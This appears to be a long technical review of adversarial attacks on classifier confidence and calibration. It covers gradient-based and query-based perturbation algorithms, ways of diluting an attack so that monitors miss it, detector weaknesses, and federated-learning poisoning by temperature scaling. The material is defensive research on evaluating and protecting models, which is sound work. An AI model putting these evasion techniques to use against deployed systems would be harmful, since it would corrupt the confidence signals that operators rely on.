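Some improved estimators are unsafe to use against an attacker. Roelofs and colleagues propose one that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They reason that in any sensible model more confident answers are right more often, so a fall in accuracy must be due to chance. For ordinary models, their estimator detects more miscalibration than the standard ECE. But the swap makes the less confident answers right more often than the confident ones. The estimator would then put all 100 answers in a single bin and report an error of |0.80 − 0.80| = 0.

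The number of bins matters too. Wide bins can hide gaps of opposite sign, while narrow bins contain few answers and so a lot of noise. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that with B bins of equal width and n labels, the expected error of the estimate is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B × ln 2 / n)

where L limits how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. More bins make the first term smaller and the second larger. With the best choice of B, the bound shrinks with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many labels. The bound is loose (with L = 1 and 1,000 labels it is still about 0.27), so the rate at which it shrinks is more informative than its size.

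Deciding whether a model is miscalibrated is easier than measuring by how much. Under a similar limit on steepness, Lee, Huang and colleagues prove that the smallest calibration error a test can reliably detect shrinks as n to the power −2/5, where n is the number of labels, and that no test can do better in general. Halving the detectable error takes 5.7 times as many labels, compared with four times for the simple gap between average confidence and accuracy.

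*V-ECE* shows another reason that estimating calibration error is easier than it looks. Its estimator replaces the bins with a fitted classifier, and for ordinary ECE the classifier only has to predict whether accuracy is above or below confidence at each point, not by how much. Getting the direction wrong matters only in proportion to the gap at that point, and the direction is easiest to get right where the gap is large.

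Lee, Huang and colleagues also prove that if accuracy can vary arbitrarily fast with confidence, no test on a finite sample can reliably detect miscalibration. In one of their simulations, the model alternated between overconfidence and underconfidence across narrow bands of confidence. A test with a fixed number of bins failed to detect bands narrower than a bin, and more data did not help. An attacker could imitate this pattern but would gain little, because someone who accepts every answer above 0.9 still gets the accuracy they expect if the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in that range.

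With enough labels, a test also detects the miscalibration that models have without any attack. Lee, Huang and colleagues tested three ordinary image classifiers on 10,000 images, and all three were significantly miscalibrated, with ECEs of 2.0% to 2.2%. A model with a low ECE can still fail the test. After the same standard correction, one classifier passed with an ECE of 1.13% and another failed with 0.62%. A defender who wants to detect an attack should therefore compare the model's calibration with its earlier calibration rather than with perfect calibration.

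### Attacks on a small share of the traffic

The swap was easy to find with labels because it affected every case. If the attacker applies it to only 1% of the traffic, the gaps in the pooled data shrink a hundredfold and ECE rises from 0 to 0.003. That is less than the ECE of about 0.01 that chance alone produces with 15 bins and 15,000 labels. The error rate among accepted answers rises from 10% to 10.23%, and detecting that takes about 130,000 labelled accepted answers instead of 20.

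Diluting a misclassification attack also makes it harder to notice. If an attacker flips every right answer in 1% of the traffic, accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%, and an accuracy monitor needs about 20,000 labels to detect the change. Neither this attack nor the diluted swap is likely to show up in a monthly check of a few hundred cases, although the swap is better hidden.

Defenders do better if they can look at the affected cases separately. Suppose a bank has 100 branches of equal size, and the attacker applies the swap at only one of them. The bank labels 50 accepted answers from each branch, 5,000 in all, and investigates any branch with 14 or more errors. An ordinary branch averages 5 errors, and the attacked one about 17. The bank catches the attacked branch about 80% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm among the other 99 is about 3%.

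This requires labels from every branch, and one respondent to Naveed and colleagues reported that labels were too unevenly spread to check fairness across subgroups. It also requires the bank to divide its cases the same way the attacker does. If the attacked cases are spread evenly over all the branches, each branch's error rate rises by only 0.23 points, and the bank again needs about 130,000 labels.

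## Experiments that alter the inputs of classifiers

Using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attacker can find suitable changes for a trained network and real inputs, which the arithmetic so far does not establish. Later studies measured the effect on calibration, tried attacks that need no true labels, and moved from images to networks of linked records.

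### The 2021 attack

The attack treats each image separately:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence, which gives the direction in which each pixel value must change to raise it.
2. If the model's answer is wrong, move every pixel value by ε in that direction. If the answer is right, move every value by ε the opposite way.
3. Run the model on the new image, and keep the image if the answer is still the same.
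4. If the answer has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If nothing works, leave the image alone.

In the black-box tests, the gradient came from ten substitute networks, all ResNet50s, a common design for image classifiers. The table gives the results on 50,000 images, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. None of the attacks changed accuracy. The last column gives the AURC for deferring answers in random order, which equals the error rate.

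| Target network | Accuracy | AURC before | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 239.9 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 | 223.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 | 281.5 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 81.0 | 209.8 | 359.7 | 228.5 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 93.7 | 207.8 | 298.2 | 265.2 |

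With a budget of 0.005, the attack on ResNet50 raised AURC from 69.9 to 436.9. Deferring the least confident answers would then have worked much worse than deferring answers at random. But ResNet50 was the easiest target, because the substitutes shared its design. The same budget raised the AURC of the other four networks by a factor of 2.6 to 3.1, and their confidence was still a better guide than chance. Only the largest budget made confidence worse than chance for all five networks.

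White-box attacks came close to the worst possible result. If a share e of all answers is wrong and the wrong answers have the highest confidence, AURC is about

e × (1 − ln e)

For EfficientNetB0, e is 0.223, which gives a value of 558 when scaled by 1,000. The white-box attack with a budget of 0.005 reached 553. If a user had accepted only the 20% most confident answers, almost all of them would have been wrong.

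An operator with labels could have noticed these attacks from the usual training loss, without computing AURC or ECE. The black-box attack on ResNet50 with a budget of 0.005 raised that loss from 0.96 to 2.62 without changing accuracy. Monitoring loss is therefore a much better defence against these attacks than monitoring accuracy.

### How small the changes were

Galil and El-Yaniv argue that their attack needs smaller perturbations than a misclassification attack. They did not compare the two experimentally, but their figures can be used for a rough comparison, because their algorithm shrinks a perturbation only when that perturbation has changed the classifier's answer.

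In the white-box test on EfficientNetB0 with a budget of 0.005, the average perturbation was 0.0026, or 51% of the budget. At most 51% of the images can have kept the full step, so the full step changed the answer on at least 49% of the images. For the other four networks, the full step changed the answer on at least 55% of the images. A misclassification attack of the same size would therefore often have worked too.

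With a tenth of that budget, the average perturbation was 89% of the maximum. The attack used at most half the budget on every image where the full step changed the answer, so these were at most 22% of the images. Yet AURC rose from 69 to 292, which is worse than random order. At this size, the confidence attack does have the advantage that the geometric argument predicts.

However, a perturbation of 0.0005 is only about an eighth of one step in pixel value. Saving the changed picture as an ordinary image file would round the perturbation away, so an attacker would have to feed numbers directly into the network. A perturbation of 0.005 would survive the rounding. Obadinma and colleagues describe budgets of 0.05, or about 13 steps, as low.

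A larger perturbation can do less damage. When a user accepted more than 60% of VGG16's answers, the black-box attack caused more errors among the accepted answers with a perturbation of 0.005 than with one of 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that one large step may overshoot and that several small steps might work better.

### Other ways of estimating confidence

Some systems take their confidence from an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. This gave some protection. In a white-box attack with a budget of 0.0005, AURC rose to 269 for a single ResNet50 but only to 134 for an ensemble of ten. With a budget of 0.005, most of the benefit disappeared, and AURC rose to 555 for the single network and 511 for the ensemble.

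Ledda and colleagues, by contrast, found ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested. The findings are compatible because the studies differed in what they compared and measured. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks and measured how well confidence ranked the answers. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles mainly with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and measured how far an attacker could reduce the disagreement between the outputs. The largest perturbation cut the variance to about a millionth for an ensemble of five and about a ten-thousandth for a network trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues expect larger ensembles to be more robust, as they were in the ImageNet tests.

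Dropout helped a little against Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack. At an attack budget of 0.005, VGG16's AURC reached 208 without dropout and 189 with it, whether the dropout model combined 10 passes or 30.

The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a design with an extra output that learns which answers to accept. A SelectiveNet built on VGG16 accepted 77.8% of its answers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 0.67% of the accepted answers were wrong. Under attack, with the same share accepted, 8.29% were wrong. The model got 6.46% of all pictures wrong, so the highest possible figure was 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%, which means that nearly all of its mistakes were among the accepted answers. This version of the attack targeted only the ordinary softmax confidence, not the extra output.

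In all these tests the attacker knew the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv propose using another model's answers instead, but this would probably weaken the attack. Whenever both models made the same mistake, the attacker would treat the wrong answer as correct and lower the model's confidence in it.

### Calibration error under four attacks

Obadinma and colleagues measured calibration instead of ranking, and three of their four attacks need no true labels. One of their targets was a ResNet50 with an accuracy of 0.881 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The black-box attacks had these effects:

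| Attack | Needs true labels | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | No | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | No | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Yes | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | No | 0.558 | 0.514 |

Knowing the correct labels helped the attacker raise expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly here. Most of this model's answers are right, so lowering confidence on every answer raises ECE nearly as much as lowering it on the correct answers and raising it on the mistakes. The overconfidence attack reached an ECE of roughly 0.12, about the highest that raising confidence alone can produce at this accuracy. The other three attacks cut average confidence almost in half, which an operator could see without labels.

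The pattern was similar for traffic signs, a third set of pictures and a vision transformer. Across the six combinations of network and task, underconfidence attacks produced an ECE between 0.36 and 0.57, while overconfidence attacks had small effects and sometimes lowered ECE. Larger networks were not clearly safer. A maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE of five networks of different sizes to between 0.53 and 0.62, though the average number of queries per image rose from 53 for the smallest ResNet to 122 for the largest transformer.

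Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it in all twelve comparisons that Obadinma and colleagues made from equal starting points. When the ResNet50 classified traffic signs with a confidence of about 0.9, lowering that confidence by 0.1 took 12 queries on average and raising it took 98. The difference was smaller from a starting confidence of 0.8 (9 queries against 19). This fits the earlier margin calculation, in which each further rise takes a larger change as confidence nears 1.

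The totals for the full attacks seem to contradict this. On CIFAR-100, an overconfidence attack on ResNet50 took an average of 16 queries per image, and an underconfidence attack took 74. But the overconfidence attack stops once confidence passes 0.99, and many images probably started close to that, since the median for that attack was one query.

### When a copied attack changes the answers

An attacker may prepare images on one model and use them on another. Obadinma and colleagues prepared underconfidence attacks on a vision transformer and gave the images to an ensemble of that transformer and a ResNet50. The white-box version lowered the ensemble's average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637 but raised its expected calibration error only from 0.028 to 0.048.

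The ensemble's ECE was low after the copied attack, but its accuracy had fallen sharply. This can be inferred from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error, which Obadinma and colleagues also report. It is the largest running gap between confidence and correct answers when the answers are sorted by confidence, and it is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. After the attack it was 0.014, so accuracy must have been within 0.014 of average confidence, which puts it between 0.62 and 0.65. The same reasoning puts accuracy above 0.90 before the attack. The attack had therefore changed many of the answers, and anyone checking accuracy against labels would have noticed.

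This happened because the attacker checked the answers only on the transformer. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacker also works with substitutes but checks the target model's answer to every changed image. An attacker who cannot query the target cannot be sure that the answers will stay the same.

### Raising confidence on everything

Ledda and colleagues studied overconfidence attacks that use no labels and are free to change the model's answers. One pushes each image towards the class the model already predicts, and another makes the model's repeated outputs agree. Neither reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is expected for the first, because pushing an image towards its predicted class moves it away from the decision boundary.

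The effect is most harmful for inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, because every answer to them is wrong. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures with 900 from CIFAR-100 and gave them to models that could assign only the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Without an attack, confidence helped to separate the two sets. As the perturbations of the CIFAR-100 pictures grew, the models began to reject CIFAR-10 pictures first. The attacker needed to know which pictures came from CIFAR-100, but not what any picture showed.

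Keeping the answers unchanged was harder in image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Predictions are naturally uncertain at the edges of objects, and making repeated outputs agree left much of that uncertainty in place. Forcing every pixel into one class, usually "background", removed the uncertainty but also removed the object from the output, which a person could notice at once.

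Ledda and colleagues also ran an attack designed to cause wrong answers. Uncertainty rose as an image approached and crossed the decision boundary, then fell as the attack made the model favor the new class more strongly. *CalCErt* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, notes that misclassification attacks damage calibration as well as accuracy. A calibration audit can therefore expose attacks on either answers or confidence, but the defender may not be able to tell from the result which kind occurred.

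In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) add a general measure of how far an attacker can shift a model's uncertainty. For each input, they search for the lowest and highest uncertainty that an attacker can reach within the budget. The difference between these values caps the change that any more specific attack can cause, including one that uses true labels. They apply this measure to networks trained to resist misclassification attacks.

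### Adding and removing links

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to graph neural networks. These classify the nodes of a network, such as bank accounts connected by payments, using information from each node's neighbours. The attacker adds or removes links to a chosen node. Changing a single link may be enough to flip the answer, and the attacker cannot halve that change because a link is either present or absent.

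The white-box attack estimates how each possible change would affect the model's confidence in the node's predicted class and that class's lead over the runner-up. It gives less weight to changes that would probably flip the answer. If the answer flips anyway, the next step tries to restore it. The attack also continues from several altered versions of the network, in case the change that looks best at first turns out not to work.

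The full attack lowered confidence in all 100 attempts, by an average of 0.364. A simpler attack adapted from earlier work succeeded in 76 attempts and lowered confidence by 0.285 on average. But changing links at random also succeeded in all 100 attempts and lowered confidence by 0.237, about two thirds of the full attack's reduction. Much of the reduction therefore didn't depend on choosing which links to change, and ordinary changes to a network might have similar effects.

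The effect on calibration varied widely. On PubMed, a set of medical papers linked by citations, a model corrected with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.055 before the attack, 0.074 under the simpler underconfidence attack and 0.135 under the full one. These values may not be comparable with those for images, because Dang and colleagues define ECE class by class in their proofs.

The attack is required to preserve the answer only for the target node. Adding a link also changes the information that reaches the node at the other end, so that node's answer could change. Preserving the target's answer is therefore a weaker guarantee in a graph than in a set of separate photographs.

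### From benchmarks to systems in use

These experiments show that an attacker can make a classifier's confidence unreliable without changing its accuracy. They don't show that anyone has done this to a system in use. The targets were research models on public datasets, and the attackers had advantages that a real attacker may lack, such as true labels, the model's parameters or control over every input in the test.

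Dang and colleagues argue that developers would quickly notice a fall in accuracy but would keep using a model if only its confidence were corrupted. This is plausible, but their experiments included no developers or monitoring. They also give a hypothetical example of a fraudster who links an account to trusted accounts to make it look legitimate. Obadinma and colleagues tested detectors, which mostly performed worse on confidence attacks than on misclassification attacks.

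Preparing an attack can also leave traces that are not in the finished image. The black-box maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100 sent the ResNet50 an average of 73 slightly different versions of each image. An operator who logs queries could search for such series without using labels or confidence scores. The search would find nothing if the attacker had prepared the images on a private copy of the model.

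## How detectors and defences built for wrong answers perform

The loan company relied on an AI firewall as well as its accuracy figures. Galil and El-Yaniv expected such a detector to miss their attack because its perturbations are small. Obadinma and colleagues later tested three detectors on attacks against a ResNet50. Most confidence attacks were harder to detect than misclassification attacks built on the same algorithm, but gradient-based overconfidence attacks were about as easy to detect. The difference seems to come largely from how much each attack altered the images.

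### Three detectors

Each detector reduces an image to a list of numbers and passes the list to logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked images.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how an image's neighbours are spaced inside the model. The detector takes the model's internal values for the image at one layer and finds the distances r(1) to r(k) to the k nearest images in a batch. Then

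LID = −1 / [average of ln(r(i)/r(k))]

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data have around a point, using the distances to its nearest neighbours. The more dimensions there are, the closer the neighbours' distances tend to be to the largest one. For example, distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 give an LID of 3.5, while 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 give 10.5. Attacked images tend to have different LID values from clean or randomly noisy ones, and the LID detector combines the values from several layers.

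The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal values lie from those of the nearest class. Let h be the values at a layer, μ(c) their average over the training images of class c, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how the values normally vary. The squared distance is

M = minimum over classes c of (h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c))

A small shift has a large effect in a direction where the values vary little. A shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 where the standard deviation is 1, and 25 where it is 0.1.

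SpectralDefense uses a Fourier transform to break the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and records the strength of each. The version that Obadinma and colleagues chose uses only the image, not the model's answer, confidence or internal values.

### Detection rates

The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect detection gives 100. The query-based attacks use Square Attack, which tries random square patches of colour. The gradient-based ones use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient. "Wrong" stands for the misclassification attack, and "under" and "over" stand for the two confidence attacks.

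| Images | Detector | Query: wrong | Query: under | Query: over | Gradient: wrong | Gradient: under | Gradient: over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LID | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SpectralDefense | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 100 | 74.9 | 94.2 |
| Caltech-101 | LID | 70.2 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 84.8 | 53.6 | 89.1 |
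| Caltech-101 | Mahalanobis | 88.9 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 91.6 | 60.1 | 90.6 |
| Caltech-101 | SpectralDefense | 98.0 | 59.1 | 51.8 | 93.4 | 67.8 | 93.7 |
| Traffic signs | LID | 86.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 95.5 | 83.7 | 74.4 | 100 | 94.6 | 97.9 |
| Traffic signs | SpectralDefense | 99.1 | 83.0 | 50.4 | 99.4 | 94.8 | 99.0 |

For the query-based attacks, the average AUC over the nine rows falls from 92 for misclassification to 73 for underconfidence and 65 for overconfidence. SpectralDefense is nearly perfect against the misclassification attack but does little better than guessing against the overconfidence attack.

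However, the detectors caught gradient-based overconfidence attacks almost as well as misclassification attacks, with averages of 94 and 95. The average for underconfidence attacks was 76. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, LID and SpectralDefense detected the overconfidence attack slightly better than the misclassification attack. On traffic signs, all three detectors caught most gradient-based attacks of either kind.

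Maximum miscalibration attacks, which mostly lower confidence when a model is accurate, gave results close to those of underconfidence attacks in most cases.

### What a lower AUC costs a defender

The Mahalanobis detector's fall from 99.8 to 90.2 on CIFAR-100 is more serious than it may look, because its detection accuracy fell from 98.9% to 80.5%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are attacked, and the detector makes errors equally often on clean and attacked images. It catches about 99 misclassification attacks and raises about 109 false alarms. Against the underconfidence attack, it catches about 80 and raises about 1,930 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms are real.

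A weak detector can still reveal a large attack if the defender averages its scores over many images, which requires no labels. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 54.2 corresponds to a shift of 0.15 standard deviations, which takes about 350 images to notice (7.84 / 0.15²). If the attacker alters only 1% of the images, the number rises to about 3.5 million. When the attack covers all the traffic, the average confidence gives a much clearer warning than the detector, as in the earlier experiments.

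### Whether the comparison was fair

All these attacks had the same perturbation budget of 0.05, but they used it very differently.

Square Attack usually starts by covering the whole image with thin vertical stripes at full strength. Obadinma and colleagues removed this step from the confidence attacks because it tended to change the answer. Regular stripes stand out in a Fourier transform, which may be why SpectralDefense did so well against the misclassification attack. Because SpectralDefense uses only the image, its lower scores on the confidence attacks must come from differences in the perturbations, not directly from the unchanged answer.

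The gradient-based attacks also differed in how much they changed the image. To avoid flipping the answer, the underconfidence attack discarded 95% of the pixel updates at each step, while the overconfidence attack discarded 20%. Each update changed a pixel value by about 0.02, and there were ten steps. In the underconfidence attack, a pixel value therefore received half an update on average and changed by an average of at most 0.01. In the overconfidence attack, it received eight updates on average, enough to reach the limit of 0.05. The overconfidence attack thus perturbed the image more, and it was also the one that the detectors caught about as often as the misclassification attack.

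Detection depends on the type of image as well as the size of the perturbation. The same underconfidence settings gave AUCs of 54 to 68 on Caltech-101 and 89 to 95 on traffic signs.

The query-based overconfidence attack finished at least half the images in each of the three sets after a single query, so many of these "attacked" images can have changed very little, if at all. Unchanged images pull the AUC towards 50, but they don't fully account for the low scores. If half the images were unchanged, SpectralDefense's 52.3 on CIFAR-100 would still mean an AUC of only about 55 on the rest.

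These differences weaken the general claim more than the practical one. An attacker who wants to keep the answer has a good reason to use lighter perturbations, which the detectors often missed. But an attacker who wants a wrong answer could also use a lighter perturbation, by stopping just past the decision boundary. By the earlier margin calculation, that takes only slightly more change than lowering the confidence until two classes nearly tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a confidence attack would be harder to detect than a misclassification attack that also kept its perturbation small.

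### What the detectors had learned

The attacks used to train the detectors also matter. Obadinma and colleagues tuned settings separately for each case and reported the best result, but they do not say whether they trained the detectors on misclassification attacks or on the confidence attack being tested.

If the detectors were trained on the same confidence attack, their low scores are strong evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because even a defender with examples of it would miss much of it. If they were trained on misclassification attacks, the scores show only that the detectors transfer poorly, and retraining them on the confidence attack might recover much of the lost performance. Either way, reporting the best setting overstates their performance, since a defender has to choose the settings before the attack.

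One defence in the same study fits separate temperatures for clean images, images under underconfidence attack and images under overconfidence attack, then predicts which one to use for a new image from the model's internal values. After a maximum miscalibration attack, the ResNet50's ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.617 with this defence and 0.606 without it. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the difficulty of recognising which attack had occurred. This is some evidence that having examples of confidence attacks does not solve the problem, though the defence predicts a temperature and is not a dedicated detector.

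The three detectors date from 2018 and 2021. According to *AEGIS* (2026), LID and Mahalanobis detectors often do worse on deeper networks and complex images. *AEGIS* also describes an older approach that treats low confidence as a sign of tampering. Such a detector would flag many images under an underconfidence attack, but sending them to a person for review would be exactly what the attacker wanted. An overconfidence attack would make the detector less likely to flag an image.

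None of the attacks in the comparison tried to evade the detectors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows how they work. This applies to both kinds of attack, so even the high scores against misclassification and gradient-based overconfidence attacks may drop against such an attacker.

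Human inspection may not help much either. Obadinma and colleagues used GradCAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image most responsible for a model's answer. The highlighted areas barely moved under attack, even on images where the model's confidence had changed by at least ten percentage points. The researchers did not run the same comparison for misclassification attacks.

### Adversarial training

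A defender can also try to make the model itself harder to attack. Adversarial training searches, for each training image x with label y, for the perturbation that raises the model's loss most, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

minimise over parameters: average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)]

This is a standard defence against misclassification. The studies disagree about whether it protects confidence as well.

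Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained network, an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp. The table compares its AURC (multiplied by 1,000) with that of the ordinary version.

| Training | No attack | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.1 | 291.5 | 553.3 | 185.1 | 300.9 |
| AdvProp | 73.4 | 144.7 | 569.9 | 127.3 | 295.5 |

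Adversarial training helps considerably at the smaller perturbation budgets, but not significantly at the largest. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude only that it brings no significant gain. Yet with a white-box budget of 0.0005, the attack raised AURC by 222 for the ordinary network and by 71 for the one trained with AdvProp. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training fails because it prepares a network for large perturbations, and that training on smaller ones might help. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, since the protection appears at the smaller budgets and vanishes at the larger ones.

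AdvProp is also a weak test of the defence. It was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images. The network keeps separate internal statistics for clean and attacked training images, and after training it uses only the statistics for clean images.

Ledda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their follow-up study, which covers 23 networks trained specifically to resist misclassification attacks. Their theory treats a problem with two classes. Let z be the true probability of one class, and β the most by which an attacker can shift the model's probability for it. Ordinary training leads the model towards an output of z. Adversarial training instead leads it towards

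z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the output is 0.74, and an attacker can lower it to 0.54 without changing the answer. Adversarial training thus makes a model less confident than it should be, so an overconfidence attack must raise its confidence by more to make it overconfident. Resistance to flipped answers also helps against underconfidence attacks, because with two classes the model is most uncertain at the decision boundary.

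However, the formula takes β as given and doesn't prove that adversarial training reduces it. Ledda and colleagues offer the theory only as a guide.

The experiments agree with the prediction of underconfidence. Before any attack, 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident by signed ECE. An overconfidence attack made only nine of the 23 overconfident on this measure. For one ImageNet network, the attack moved signed ECE from 0.17 to 0.01, closer to the ideal of zero.

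This protection leaves the model underconfident even when nobody attacks it. One CIFAR-10 network that was among the hardest to shift was right 86% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 47%. Another network ranked first, but Ledda and colleagues mark its result as unreliable because its design hides the gradients that their attack needs.

The protection also varied when the attacker disguised unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from classes the networks had never seen, and raised confidence only on the unfamiliar ones. For five of the six networks, the chance that an unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

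### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different kinds of training and measured different effects. Galil and El-Yaniv used true labels to damage the ranking of answers by confidence. Ledda and colleagues used no labels and measured how far uncertainty and average calibration could shift. Adversarial training could limit those shifts and still leave the ranking vulnerable. If it lowers two confidences from 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.65 and 0.60, even a small attack can swap their order.

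Ledda and colleagues' tables also include no results for an undefended network, so they don't show how much of the robustness comes from adversarial training. Their underconfidence attack could change answers as well as confidence. When accuracy falls along with confidence, signed ECE understates how far confidence fell.

Obadinma and colleagues provide the missing comparison for a single attack. The table shows the ResNet50's ECE after a query-based maximum miscalibration attack.

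| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Training on misclassification attacks | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Training on confidence attacks | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| Misleading the attacker's queries | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Training on misclassification attacks helped on all three tasks, though it cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%. Surprisingly, it helped more than training on confidence attacks. This may be because the misclassification training used a budget of 0.1, twice that of the test attack, while the confidence training used 0.05 and discarded many of the updates. The result does not show that confidence attacks are inherently worse for training. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that training on images a model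 classifies correctly but with low confidence is an effective defence.

### Defences that change the output

The defence that misleads attackers who query the model was also designed for misclassification attacks. It slightly alters the model's output scores so that an attacker who tries changes one by one searches in the wrong direction. This works whether the attacker is looking for a wrong answer or a different confidence, which is probably why the defence also worked so well against attacks on confidence. An attacker who knows the model's parameters does not need the altered scores.

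Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for confidence attacks, maps all confidences into a narrow, high range. With a range of 0.8 to 1, a confidence p becomes 0.8 + 0.2p. This gives a low ECE when the model is accurate, because most of its answers should have high confidence. But it keeps the confidences in the same order, so it does not correct an attack that ranks wrong answers above right ones. If an attack has left a wrong answer at 0.99 and a right one at 0.20, they become 0.998 and 0.84, and a threshold of 0.9 still accepts the wrong answer and defers the right one.

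Randomised smoothing averages the model's output over many noisy copies of the input and proves a lower limit on confidence. Obadinma and colleagues tested it on 100 CIFAR-100 images. The limits for attacked and clean images did not differ clearly, but average certified accuracy was 74% on clean images, 59% after an underconfidence attack and 76% after an overconfidence attack. An underconfidence attack that preserves every answer of the original model can therefore still cause errors in a smoothed version. A defender could run both versions and look for images on which their answers differ, although answers to naturally ambiguous images would also differ.

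## Attacks that distort confidence during training

An attacker who corrupts a model during training doesn't need to alter any inputs later. Users submit ordinary pictures or loan applications, so a detector that looks for tampered inputs has nothing to find. Whoever runs the training or inspects the finished model has to notice the attack instead.

### Training at a different temperature

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of the same model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. The server averages the changes into a new shared model and sends it back for the next round.

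In the Temperature Scaling Attack of Lee and colleagues, malicious participants divide the class scores by a temperature τ while they train. The finished model doesn't divide its scores, so it reports a different confidence from the one the attackers trained. With two classes, let m be the chosen class's lead in score. Training adjusts m until

1 / [1 + exp(−m/τ)]

matches how often the answer is right. Suppose that is 70% of the time. At a temperature of 5, m has to grow to 4.24, and without the division the model reports a confidence of 0.99. At a temperature of 0.5, m stops at 0.42 and the model reports 0.60. Temperatures above 1 therefore produce overconfidence, and temperatures below 1 produce underconfidence. Honest participants dilute the effect.

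The answers hardly change because a temperature does not change the order of the classes. The attackers also use real data with correct labels, so their training still teaches the model the right answers. They adjust the size of their training steps too, which keeps their updates similar to those of honest participants.

An unusual training temperature doesn't prove bad intent. In *Improving Local Training in Federated Learning via Temperature Scaling*, Lee, Kim and Ko (2024) changed the temperature to speed up federated learning and reported that models converged up to six times faster.

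### Results on three image tasks

The main experiments had 50 participants, 13 of them malicious, and the server picked five at random in each of 100 rounds. The table gives averages over five runs. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. A temperature of 1 means that every participant trained honestly.

| Task | Attackers' temperature | Accuracy | ECE | Signed ECE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
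| MNIST | 1 | 91.57% | 3.11% | +3.06% | 0.29 |
| MNIST | 5 | 91.09% | 5.02% | −5.01% | 0.43 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 91.40% | 5.29% | +5.28% | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 68.55% | 1.56% | −0.84% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 67.63% | 13.46% | −13.43% | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 68.27% | 7.72% | +7.72% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 36.24% | 15.59% | −15.59% | 2.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 37.57% | 38.19% | −38.18% | 4.15 |
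| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 35.41% | 11.62% | −2.93% | 2.69 |

At a temperature of 5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.9 points, while ECE rose from 1.56% to 13.46%. Accuracy already varied by about 0.7 points between runs without the attack that used different random starting points, so an accuracy monitor could not have distinguished the attack from random variation. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 1.3 points and ECE rose from 15.59% to 38.19%.

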